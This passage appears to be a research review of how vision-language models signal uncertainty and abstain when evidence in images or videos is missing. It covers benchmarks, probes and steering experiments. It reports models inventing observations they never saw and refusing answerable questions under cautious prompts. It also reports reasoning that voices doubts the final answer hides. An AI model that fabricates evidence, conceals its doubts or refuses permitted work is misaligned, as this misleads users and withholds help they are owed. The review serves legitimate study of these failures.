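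Their first measure, the Uncertainty Reflection Rate, is the share of items whose score rises after an edit. They computed it for three signals that measure how much ten sampled answers differ, but not for semantic entropy. They tested each edit on one dataset with one model at a time, and counted that setting as a success if the rate was clearly higher than resampling alone produces. Edits to the picture succeeded in 117 of 168 settings, edits to the question in 61 of 120, and edits to the relation in 16 of 40.

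Harmless edits, used as a control, show that the signals don't respond to just any change in the input. Light compression, a thin crop, a small change in brightness, a change of punctuation and a paraphrase left the rate within 0.02 of the resampling level, while damaging edits to the same items raised it by 0.11 to 0.20.

The low figure for the relation between picture and question combines two different results. One of the three edits darkened the region that the question refers to, and uncertainty rose clearly in 12 of 24 settings. In the other two, GPT-4o rewrote the question, and uncertainty rose clearly in only 4 of 16 settings. Nobody checked the rewritten questions, so many may not have been ambiguous.

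CLEVR allows a cleaner test, because its scene records list exactly which objects fit a description. In a scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere, only one of them yellow, "What shape is the yellow metal object?" has one answer and "What shape is the metal object?" has two. On Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, edits that made a question ambiguous in this way raised the rate by 0.28 more than edits that kept the answer unique. Some of the rise may come from replies that list all the matching objects, which are reasonable answers but differ in wording.

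### Rising uncertainty and new errors

A signal can rise after most edits without identifying which answers the edits made wrong. The second measure, the Hallucination Consistency Coefficient, is the correlation between the change in a signal and whether a right answer became wrong. Wang and colleagues computed it on CLEVR for 1,902 combinations of signal, model, edit and question type. It was clearly positive in 693 and clearly negative in 115. Among questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, the change in signal separated answers that became wrong from those that stayed right with a median AUROC of only 0.60.

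The score after the edit did better than the change in score, with a median of 0.69 overall and 0.72 for semantic entropy. Suppose one answer's score rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and the answer stays right, while another's rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and the answer becomes wrong. The first score changes more, but the second ends higher. A deployed system sees only the degraded picture, so it would use the final score. The 0.60 for the change in score shows that the signals track damage poorly, but it understates how useful they are for abstention.

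These medians also include some unreliable cases. Nearly a third of the combinations had fewer than ten spoiled answers. About 80% of the spoiled answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the output length limit, and without them its median AUROC for the change in score falls from 0.66 to 0.50. One of the edits inverts colors, so an answer that no longer matches the original color may describe the edited picture correctly.

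Wang and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They chose the strength of the edits by eye and did not measure how often people could still answer the questions. The photographs come from VizWiz's training data, which current models may have seen. The AUROCs for the labeled groups have intervals of ±0.04 to ±0.07, too wide to rank signals with similar scores. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lead of 0.041 in the cross-modal group disappeared when they drew new samples. The benchmark also tests only uncertainty that comes from the input, so it doesn't show whether a signal detects that the model never learned a fact.

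### Image-aware estimators against simpler baselines

VL-Uncertainty, VAUQ and BICR each build on a simpler signal by changing the image. Wang and colleagues compared each estimator with a version that lacks its main addition. The table lists the AUROC for separating poor pictures from clean ones, with each estimator followed by its baseline.

| Comparison | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 4 12B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
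|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Uncertainty / semantic entropy with the same sampling | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.60 |
| VAUQ / same score with random patches hidden | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| BICR / same probe without the ranking loss | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.534 / 0.535 |

VL-Uncertainty does slightly worse than sampling from the unchanged image and question. This fits the suspicion that its original advantage came partly from a fixed threshold. The test is also unfavorable to the method, because blurring an already blurred photograph may change little.

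VAUQ beats its baseline on all three models, but only by a few hundredths, so choosing patches by attention helps a little. Hiding the patches raised entropy less on poor pictures than on clean ones, as expected if a poor picture contributes less to the answer.

BICR has the highest value in the table on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but is close to chance on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Even on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its AUROC for the cross-modal group is only 0.54. Wang and colleagues trained BICR on only 430 CLEVR questions, whereas its designers trained it on everyday photographs, so any failure here may be due to the training data. Still, the results show that a probe trained on synthetic scenes can work on real photographs with one model and perform close to chance with another.

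None of this directly contradicts the estimators' original results. Their designers tested whether a score identifies wrong answers, and a model can also give a wrong answer about a clear photograph.

### Removing frames from a video

Ortiz removed evidence from videos by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash fewer frames. The 300 multiple-choice questions covered causes, the order of events, and descriptions in equal numbers. The model received 15 to 18 frames in the full condition, with extra ones from the middle of the video, and six evenly spaced frames in the sparse condition.

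Cutting the number of frames by 67%, to six, left the median stated confidence unchanged and lowered the mean by only about 3%, from 0.832 to 0.804. Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't detect when it lacks evidence.

That comparison sets too high a standard. Confidence should follow the chance of being right, and six frames are often enough to answer correctly. Without a threshold, the error rate rose by 3.8 percentage points, to 27.4%, so a fall of 2.8 points in mean confidence is nearly in proportion. A threshold of 0.71 on stated confidence also gave almost the same error rate in both conditions, though the model answered fewer questions with six frames. This threshold would withhold the paper's main example of overconfidence, a wrong answer about two dogs given with a confidence of 0.70.

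The breakdown by question type is more worrying:

| Question type | Answered, full set | Error rate, full set | Answered, six frames | Error rate, six frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 57% | 5.3% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Order of events | 53% | 17.0% | 40% | 7.5% |
| Descriptions | 81% | 7.4% | 81% | 13.6% |
| All | 63.7% | 9.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

With six frames, the system answered descriptive questions just as often but made 11 errors instead of 6. The overall rate stayed steady because the system became more cautious on the other two question types. These counts are small, but they show how a threshold can work on average and still fail on one type of question.

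Token probability responded less than stated confidence did. Ortiz obtained it with a separate prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer. When the model saw six frames from the first half of the video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the mean probability of the chosen letter fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With frames from the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and the probability was 0.872. These conditions are better evidence of insensitivity than the evenly spaced frames, because frames from the first half can't contain an answer that depends on the end of the video.

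### Dark photographs and small models

Some edits to a picture destroy almost all the evidence in it. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 food photographs with four possible names for each dish. The edits imitated common faults of phone pictures, including motion blur, glare, compression and low light, each at three strengths. The table gives results for Qwen2-VL-2B.

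| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Token probability looked far better until the photographs became very dark. Accuracy then dropped by 77 percentage points, to slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while mean token probability dropped by less than 6 points. SmolVLM failed in the same way, with an accuracy of 42% and an AUROC of 0.54.

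The high AUROC values in the table need caution because they are based on few errors. With about 100 photographs and 99% accuracy, the value for clean pictures is based on a single error. The value for strong glare is based on about 13 errors, so it is better evidence that token probability can work on mildly degraded pictures. The failure on dark pictures is based on about 78 errors and is the most reliable result for this model. It matches the prediction that a model can settle on a misreading when the picture no longer supports any answer.

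Recalibration on clean pictures made this failure worse. The model was slightly underconfident on those pictures, so temperature scaling raised its confidence, and the calibration error in severe low light increased from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model. Such a check would catch a dark photograph, but not a sharp one that leaves out the label.

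Nearly constant confidence also occurs in larger models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 99.9% across 2,000 answers on VQA v2, although only 55.6% were right. Every answer had a confidence above 90%, so a 90% threshold would withhold none of them.

Damage to the input can also increase the share of errors made with high confidence. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), four models rated their confidence as low, medium or high. When the researchers corrupted text, video and audio together, the share of wrong answers with high confidence rose from 17.1% to 31.5%. This can happen even if the models don't become more confident, because answers that were confidently right can become wrong while the confidence stays the same.

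Because all three inputs changed at once, we can't attribute the result to video. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) could separate the inputs' effects because it replaces each one independently, in all eight combinations. Human annotators decide when the remaining evidence is too weak or contradictory to support an answer.

### The same question as text and as an image

The most direct test of transfer presents the same content as an image and as text. Xuan and colleagues did this with IsoBench and found that most models' stated confidence was less well calibrated on images, though the gap varied by subject. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.353 with graphs and 0.008 with equations. On algorithm problems, it was 0.376 with images and 0.320 with text.

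As with the overall results, a difference in accuracy could explain the gap in mathematics. The model got 60.3% of the questions right with graphs. If it got about 96% right with equations, a constant confidence of about 96% would produce both errors.

Xuan and colleagues also printed the whole question inside the image. Accuracy and calibration were both worse than with a typed question, even for o3 and o4-mini. No evidence was missing, since the image contained every word, so moving text into an image is enough to make stated confidence less reliable.

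An earlier study, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), replaced images with written descriptions and measured the token probabilities of two LLaVA models. Before the models were fine-tuned on visual tasks, they were much more confident with the descriptions than with the images. Afterwards, the difference was slight. Lower confidence on images is appropriate if a model reads them less accurately, so the smaller difference could mean either that the models read images better or that they became overconfident on them. A description can also omit a detail or state something that is hard to see in the image, so the two versions may not contain the same evidence.

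*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the picture the same and changes only whether the question names its subject. "What year was this actor born?" requires the model to recognize Tom Cruise and know his birth year, while "What year was Tom Cruise born?" requires only the birth year. To check recognition first, they ask the model whether the picture shows the correct subject, then ask the same about three wrong ones. If the model recognizes the subject but fails both versions of the question, it probably lacks the fact. If it recognizes the subject but answers correctly only when the question names it, the model knew the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture.

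One experiment creates visual gaps by degrading each picture step by step and keeping the first version in which the model no longer recognizes the subject. This is more precise than choosing the strength of a blur by eye, because it adjusts the damage to each picture and model. Probes on the hidden states could predict some of these failures before the model answered. Probes on visual tokens best predicted whether the model would recognize the subject, and probes on the end of the prompt best predicted whether it would answer correctly. Predicting whether naming the subject would help was much harder.

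In a proof-of-concept experiment, Vo and colleagues used the predictions to choose a remedy, such as repairing the image or supplying a fact, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. A single uncertainty score could be used to decide when to abstain, but not which remedy to try.

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that training a language model to take images can severely damage its calibration on text. A vision-language model could therefore show almost no gap between the text and image versions of a question because it had become unreliable on both. To detect this, researchers would need to test the original language model on the text version as well.

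## Evidence from inside the models

When a model gives an answer it has no basis for, its hidden states may be the same as for an answerable question, and then no probe could tell the two cases apart. The hidden states may also differ without the difference showing in the output. In that case, reading or changing them might help where token probability and semantic entropy fail.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

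Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in text questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then analyzed the hidden state x at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

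x ≈ Σ_j a_j d_j + b

Each direction d_j is a feature, a_j is its activation, and b is a constant. The researchers scored each feature by taking the share of unknown names that activate it and subtracting the share of known names that do. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, so it had to work for all four. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, the chosen feature responds to the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", the second presented as a Beatles song.

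The researchers used steering to show that the feature affects behavior. When they added its direction to the hidden states, the chat version of the model declined almost every question, even those about well-known players. When they removed the direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the opposite feature, for known entities, made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

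Attention heads are part of the mechanism. Some of them normally copy facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names, and steering with the unknown-entity feature makes them attend less to known names too.

A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict errors. They used only questions the model had answered, and read the hidden states just before the answer. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases about undisclosed or unresolved matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

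### The default refusal circuit in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model declines to answer by default and answers only when features for known entities inhibit that default. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, the model declined. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that artificially adding signals of familiarity overrode the refusal.

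VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that the circuit misfires when the model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. Recognition still switches off the refusal, so the model makes something up. This could explain why a model invents details about famous people but declines questions about obscure ones.

Recognition doesn't require correct knowledge of the entity. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that steering with entity features works even on an Arabic prompt where the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

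All of these experiments used written names. In a picture, an entity's appearance is spread over many visual tokens, so there is no last token to read. Vo and colleagues' probes suggest that recognition and recall leave separate traces with images too, but they don't show whether recognizing a face inhibits refusal the way recognizing a name does.

If it does, the misfire could be more common with pictures. A model may recognize a package of cheese but be unable to read the expiration date. An object can be familiar even when the photograph doesn't show the detail in question, so detecting a visual gap requires a signal for missing evidence.

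### Matched videos with and without the evidence

*TRAPSBench* tests for that signal with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. In each pair, one version has a definite answer and the other does not. The pairs form four sets that cover three kinds of unanswerability: occlusion, chaotic motion and ill-posed questions.

| Set | Pairs | Why the changed version has no answer |
|---|---|---|
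| Occlusion | 202 | An object such as a wall hides the outcome |
| Chaotic | 500 | The video stops before an unpredictable motion ends |
| Ill-posed, occlusion scenes | 202 | The full video is shown, but the question asks for a detail nobody can observe |
| Ill-posed, chaotic scenes | 500 | The full video is shown, but the question has a false premise |

One ill-posed question is "What is the weight of the red color?" Chaotic scenes include tumbling dice and a ball landing on a seesaw.

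The researchers score models with the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score:

PECS = Acc × max(0, AbsRec − FalseAbs)

Acc is accuracy on the answerable versions, AbsRec is the share of unanswerable versions on which the model abstains, and FalseAbs is the share of answerable versions on which it abstains. A model that always or never abstains scores 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 63.4% and abstained on 49.4% of unanswerable and 1.5% of answerable versions, which gives 0.634 × (0.494 − 0.015), or 0.30. Its published score is 0.292 because the researchers compute PECS for each set and then average. This was the highest score among 16 models when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. A second, guided prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

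| Model | Accuracy | Abstained when unanswerable | PECS | Abstained, guided | PECS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 0.292 | 78% | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct (235B) | 70% | 38% | 0.246 | 66% | 0.441 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 72% | 30% | 0.197 | 86% | 0.568 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% | 43% | 0.160 | 76% | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% | 28% | 0.142 | 39% | 0.155 |
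| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 0.126 | 64% | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% | 0.018 | 34% | 0.224 |

The ranking is dated because OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the effect of the guided prompt is more informative. The prompt greatly increased abstention in most models, usually with few false abstentions, although Gemma's rose from 3% to 26%.

When models answered without evidence, they usually described events that the video didn't show. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact times at which a hidden object entered the scene, hit a wall and bounced back. In samples of about 100 such answers from each of six models, 87% to 99% contained an invented observation.

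Reasoning had mixed effects on abstention. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often with reasoning turned on, by 4 to 13 percentage points depending on the set. The reasoning version of the large Qwen3-VL abstained on 72% of the ill-posed questions about chaotic scenes, compared with 82% for the ordinary version. In 24% of the reasoning version's sampled unsupported answers, the reasoning included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

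### Impossible questions and missing evidence

The median model of the 16 abstained about four times as often on ill-posed questions as on videos with missing evidence. Most of this gap comes from the chaotic scenes, where GPT-5 Pro, for instance, abstained on 24% of the ill-posed questions but only 0.4% of the videos that stopped too early.

The tasks being compared differ in difficulty. A model can reject a question about the weight of a color without looking at the video, but an interrupted video looks normal until someone asks how it ends. On average, models abstained more often in scenes with an obvious obstacle, such as a tunnel (27%), than in the other occlusion scenes (5%).

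These figures also predate a correction to the benchmark. A review of the original 226 occlusion pairs found that they used only 147 different answerable clips and that some questions didn't match their videos. The researchers discarded 24 pairs, corrected 22 and retested the models, but didn't repeat the comparison between text and video.

The new results allow that comparison for the occlusion scenes, where 14 of the 16 models abstained more often on ill-posed questions than on hidden outcomes, with a median ratio of about 3.3. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did about equally well on both. The asymmetry therefore remains in most models after the correction. But the ill-posed questions in these scenes ask for details that the video can't show, so the result isn't purely about detecting faulty wording.

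### Probes that transfer between kinds of gap

The researchers trained probes on one set and tested them on another to see whether the hidden states distinguish answerable from unanswerable versions. They did this at each of 37 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and repeated the experiment on Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B.

A probe could succeed just by detecting when the model already abstains. To control for this, the researchers kept only the pairs whose unanswerable version the model had wrongly answered. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for all pairs, then for this restricted group.

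| Trained on → tested on | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion → chaotic | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
| Chaotic → occlusion | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
| Occlusion → ill-posed, chaotic scenes | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Chaotic → ill-posed, occlusion scenes | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.48 |
| Ill-posed, chaotic → ill-posed, occlusion | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.90 / 0.69 | 0.83 / 0.76 |

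The highest value for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.91, comes from a probe trained on hidden outcomes and tested on questions with false premises. The restriction changes little for this model, so its hidden states differ even when it answers as if nothing were missing. For Gemma, some values drop sharply, which suggests those probes partly detected cases where the model was already going to abstain.

Each value comes from the layer that did best on the test set, which inflates the results. If a probe had learned nothing about answerability, and its AUROC on new data varied around 0.5 across layers with a standard deviation of 0.15, the best of 37 independent layers would average about 0.82. Neighboring layers are similar, so the actual inflation should be smaller. Layer 9 was also the best layer in three of the twelve tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, which would be unlikely if the best layer were random. Choosing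 the layer on one set and testing it on another would show how much of the results is due to selection.

A probe may also detect something other than missing evidence. When the researchers trained and tested probes on the same set, the AUROC reached 1.0 from the first layer in all three models because the two versions look different. They therefore rely on the transfer tests, but in two of those tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, the second layer performed best. A probe that early in the model is unlikely to be detecting a judgment about whether the evidence is sufficient.

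The ill-posed sets are a partial safeguard because both versions use the same video and differ only in wording. A stricter test would add a wall that hides nothing relevant. The probe would be detecting walls if it still flagged the video.

Good ranking doesn't guarantee a usable threshold either. A simpler classifier at layer 32 compares each case with the average answerable and the average unanswerable one. It detected 89% of the outcomes hidden behind a wall, but only 34% of those hidden in a tunnel and between 7% and 18% in the chaotic scenes.

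### Steering between text and video

The researchers used steering to test whether these differences can affect the answer. For each set, they computed a direction at layer 20 of Qwen3-VL-8B by subtracting the average hidden state of the answerable versions from that of the unanswerable ones. They added the direction on answerable videos to induce abstention and subtracted it on unanswerable videos to suppress abstention.

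The table shows how often the model abstained on answerable videos, with the guided prompt and the strongest setting. Most figures come from 50 videos judged by three models. For the two marked with an asterisk, the researchers searched the replies for keywords instead.

| Source of the direction | Chaotic scenes | Occlusion scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18% | 0% |
| Occlusion | 90% | 46%* |
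| Ill-posed, occlusion scenes | 100% | 48% |
| Chaotic | 70%* | 2% |
| Ill-posed, chaotic scenes | 96% | 4% |

Directions transfer between wording and video. Adding the direction derived from ill-posed questions about occlusion scenes made the model abstain on every answerable chaotic video, and subtracting it reduced abstention on unanswerable chaotic videos from 76% to 4%.

The chaotic direction is much less general. It works on chaotic scenes but has almost no effect on occlusion scenes, and it is nearly at right angles to the occlusion direction (cosine similarity −0.05). The researchers suggest that a wall makes the lack of evidence obvious, while an interrupted video still looks complete. The failure on occlusion scenes also serves as a control, because it shows that a push of this strength doesn't cause abstention in every direction.

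The effect of steering can also depend on the prompt. Without permission to say "I don't know", steering raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on answerable videos only from 0% to 1%, averaged over all the combinations tested. With permission, steering raised it from 11% to 54%. Gemma showed a weaker version of this effect, and LLaVA reached about 50% with either prompt. The relations between the directions also differ between the three models, so researchers would have to find and test a direction separately for each one.

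### Is expression the bottleneck?

*TRAPSBench* concludes that the models detect missing evidence but fail to express it. For some models, the best support comes from prompting. On chaotic videos with no answer, the guided prompt raised abstention by Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning from 10% to 93%, while false abstentions rose only from 0.2% to 3.7%. The model must have been able to tell most of the unanswerable videos from the answerable ones, since a general tendency to abstain would have affected both kinds.

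The same prompt did little for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose abstention rate rose from 1% to 6% on those videos. It also did little for Qwen3-VL-8B, which is more awkward for the argument because the probing and steering experiments mainly used that model. In the corrected evaluation, its abstention rate rose from 0.2% to 8% on chaotic videos and didn't improve on occlusion.

Yet in the steering experiment, which used the original benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 76% of unanswerable chaotic videos with the guided prompt before any steering. The later evaluation changed the questions, the number of frames and the model's numerical precision, and the paper doesn't attribute the difference in results to any one of these. How much a prompt can increase abstention therefore depends heavily on the setup.

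The models are limited by poor perception as well as by their failure to abstain. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 54% of the answerable versions correctly, so perfect abstention would raise its PECS only to 0.54. On the tumbling dice, the models averaged 25.5% accuracy when the outcome was visible, compared with 17% for random guessing among six colors.

Simulated scenes make a clean internal signal more likely because each pair differs in one deliberate way. The researchers consider them an easier test than real footage. The experiments do not show that the same direction would respond to an expiration date slightly too blurred to read.

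### Steering only when a gap seems likely

The steering experiments in *TRAPSBench* deliberately push the model toward mistakes, making it abstain on clear videos and guess on unclear ones. To be useful, steering would have to depend on the question. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) adds such a condition.

Researchers built 25,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, each with an "Unanswerable" option. They made 20,000 of these unanswerable by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or deleting the right option. They ran LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B on the questions and kept the cases where it answered or abstained correctly. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found some features that were more active before the model abstained (A) and others that were more active before it answered (C).

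For a new question, the method changes the hidden state h before the model generates its reply:

h' = h + g · α · (Σ_{j∈A} d_j − Σ_{j∈C} d_j)

Here α is the strength and each d_j has length 1. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on u, the average activation of the abstention features for this question:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

The researchers set τ halfway between the average u for abstentions and the average u for answers, and T to a quarter of the distance between them. A question whose u equals the abstention average therefore gets a gate of 0.88, and one whose u equals the answer average gets 0.12. Steering mostly reinforces an existing tendency, so it can't do much about a gap that leaves these features inactive.

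The table shows results on UNK-VQA, a test that makes questions unanswerable by altering the question or the image. The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low.

| Method | Right when answerable | Abstained when unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Prompt to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Threshold on P(True) | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
| Steering without sparse features | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
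| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

Dr. No comes first, but only 1.4 points ahead of P(True) and 0.5 ahead of steering with ordinary hidden states. The sparse features therefore add little here beyond making the intervention easier to interpret. The model is also weak on this test, where random guessing among four options would get 25% of the answerable questions right.

A second benchmark, MM-UPD, separates the reasons a question has no answer. It pairs each unanswerable question with a solvable version, and a pair counts as correct only if the model answers the solvable one and abstains on the other.

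| Reason | No steering | Best uncertainty threshold | Dr. No |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right option is missing | 24.6% | 41.3% | 30.2% |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 54.9% | 57.6% |

Steering beats the best uncertainty threshold only when the question and image don't match. It does much worse when the right option is missing, even though the researchers included such cases when they searched for features. They conclude that abstention has no universal direction, which agrees with the weak transfer of the chaotic direction in *TRAPSBench*.

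Hasanov and colleagues found a similar split on text. Steering Qwen3.5-2B with features from unanswerable mathematics problems improved its abstention on other mathematics questions, with a harmonic mean of 77.6, compared with 76.1 for the best threshold. On questions that combine several facts, a simple baseline did better than steering.

### When the model declines but entropy looks the same

If a model declines because it is uncertain, its output entropy should be higher on the questions it declines. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, tested this on three vision-language models, using 2,000 questions from each of three datasets. They ran each question with an ordinary prompt and with one telling the model to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. They call the second prompt a safety constraint, although it concerns insufficient evidence rather than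 harmful requests.

The cautious prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate on VQA v2 from 0% to 32%. The researchers then compared the questions it still answered with those it now declined. At each layer, they computed the entropy of the predicted first token and the gap between the two most likely tokens. Both measures were similar for the two groups, in all three models and with either prompt.

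This is less surprising than it seems with the cautious prompt, because a model can assign very high probability to "Not" as the first word of "Not visible". The result with the ordinary prompt is more informative, because the model answered those questions and its entropy gave little indication of which ones it would decline under the cautious prompt. The paper plots this as curves but reports no AUROC, and it doesn't test whether entropy separates right answers from wrong ones.

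The researchers also argue that the models still detect the answer in the image when they refuse to give it. Their evidence is that heavily blurring the image changes the score of the first token in refusals as well as in answers. This shows that the image influences the reply, but a refusal can depend on the image even if the model hasn't detected the answer.

A better test is to suppress the refusal with steering and observe the result. To do this, Gupta and Chakraborty kept the cautious prompt in place and subtracted the average difference between the hidden states of declined and answered questions.

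| Model and questions | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA v2 | 32% → 9% | 63% → 81% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 28% → 5% | 53% → 63% | 19% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 56% → 1% | 41% → 68% | 3% → 33% |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 36% → 10% | 55% → 85% | 9% → 5% |

On VQA v2, most of the recovered answers were right, which supports the claim that the model had refused questions it could answer from the image. On POPE, where the questions are about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 27 percentage points of right answers and 30 of wrong ones. Guessing yes or no would produce about the same split, although the steering itself may have caused some of the errors. The model's refusals on POPE therefore seem to have reflected real uncertainty that did not show up in the entropy. By contrast, nearly all of Phi-3-Vision's recovered answers to the same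 questions were right, so it had mostly been refusing questions it could answer correctly.

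## Whether models decline to answer, and what training changes

A vision-language model can have hidden states that separate answerable from unanswerable questions and still answer both kinds. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured this mismatch on ordinary, unedited photographs. They tested eleven models on 300 questions, half of them unanswerable from the photograph. They used a direct prompt, which contained only the image and the question, and a judgment prompt, which required the model to say whether the question was answerable.

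| Models | Unanswerable questions declined, direct | Answerable questions declined, direct | Unanswerable questions rejected, judgment | Answerable questions rejected, judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models | 16.3% | 2.0% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The judgment prompt also made the models reject many answerable questions, so part of the rise in rejections is a general shift toward "no". But the rise was more than twice as large on unanswerable questions, so the models could distinguish many of them from answerable ones.

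He and Chen found a direction in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that separated the two kinds of question under the judgment prompt, with an AUROC of 0.92. The same direction also worked under the direct prompt, with an AUROC of 0.90. The hidden states therefore distinguish most of these questions even when the prompt doesn't ask for a judgment, but the model rarely acts on the difference.

### Plain and strong prompts in MM-AQA

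Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made a similar comparison using diagrams and documents. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions, of which 942 are unanswerable. It takes 553 questions from ten scientific, medical and engineering subjects in MMMU, and the other 1,526 are about long documents with tables and charts.

The researchers made answerable questions unanswerable with 22 kinds of change to the image, the document or the wording. For example, they covered most of an anatomical picture with black rectangles, blurred a circuit diagram, and hid half of the document pages that a question depended on. Two vision-language models then checked each changed question. The researchers kept the questions that both models labeled unanswerable, and people reviewed those that the models labeled differently. Three annotators later confirmed 98% of a sample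 of the accepted questions.

This filter favors gaps that models can detect when asked, and the models that did the checking came from the same families as the tested ones. Low abstention on MM-AQA is therefore unlikely to result from gaps that are too subtle for the tested models to detect.

The plain prompt doesn't mention abstaining. The strong prompt warns that a wrong answer will have extreme consequences and that the user will be fined and imprisoned, and it tells the model to reply "I Don't Know" if it is unsure. The table gives results for the MMMU part, and its fourth column is calculated from the published rates. In the rows with a verifier, a second pass can reject the answer.

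| Model | System | Right when answerable | Declined when answerable | Declined when unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain prompt | 60.7% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Strong prompt | 59.7% | 5% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain prompt, verifier | 38.2% | 50% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | Plain prompt | 68.3% | 1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | Strong prompt | 61.8% | 11% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 | Plain prompt, verifier | 53.6% | 22% | 61.7% |
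| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Plain prompt | 50.0% | 1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Strong prompt | 47.3% | 2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Plain prompt, verifier | 36.0% | 29% | 56.2% |

All three models date from 2025, so the differences between prompts matter more than the absolute rates. The strong prompt raised Claude's abstention by about 40 percentage points on unanswerable questions and by only 5 on answerable ones. On the documents, it raised Claude's abstention from 17.0% to 71.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than three points.

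The strong prompt adds permission to abstain and a threat, but the threat seems unnecessary. In another condition, Madhusudhan and colleagues asked Claude to consider which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer. Claude then declined 62.8% of the unanswerable MMMU questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, both better than with the strong prompt. The same instruction worked less well on documents, where Claude declined 82.8% of unanswerable questions but its accuracy on answerable ones fell to 46.4%.

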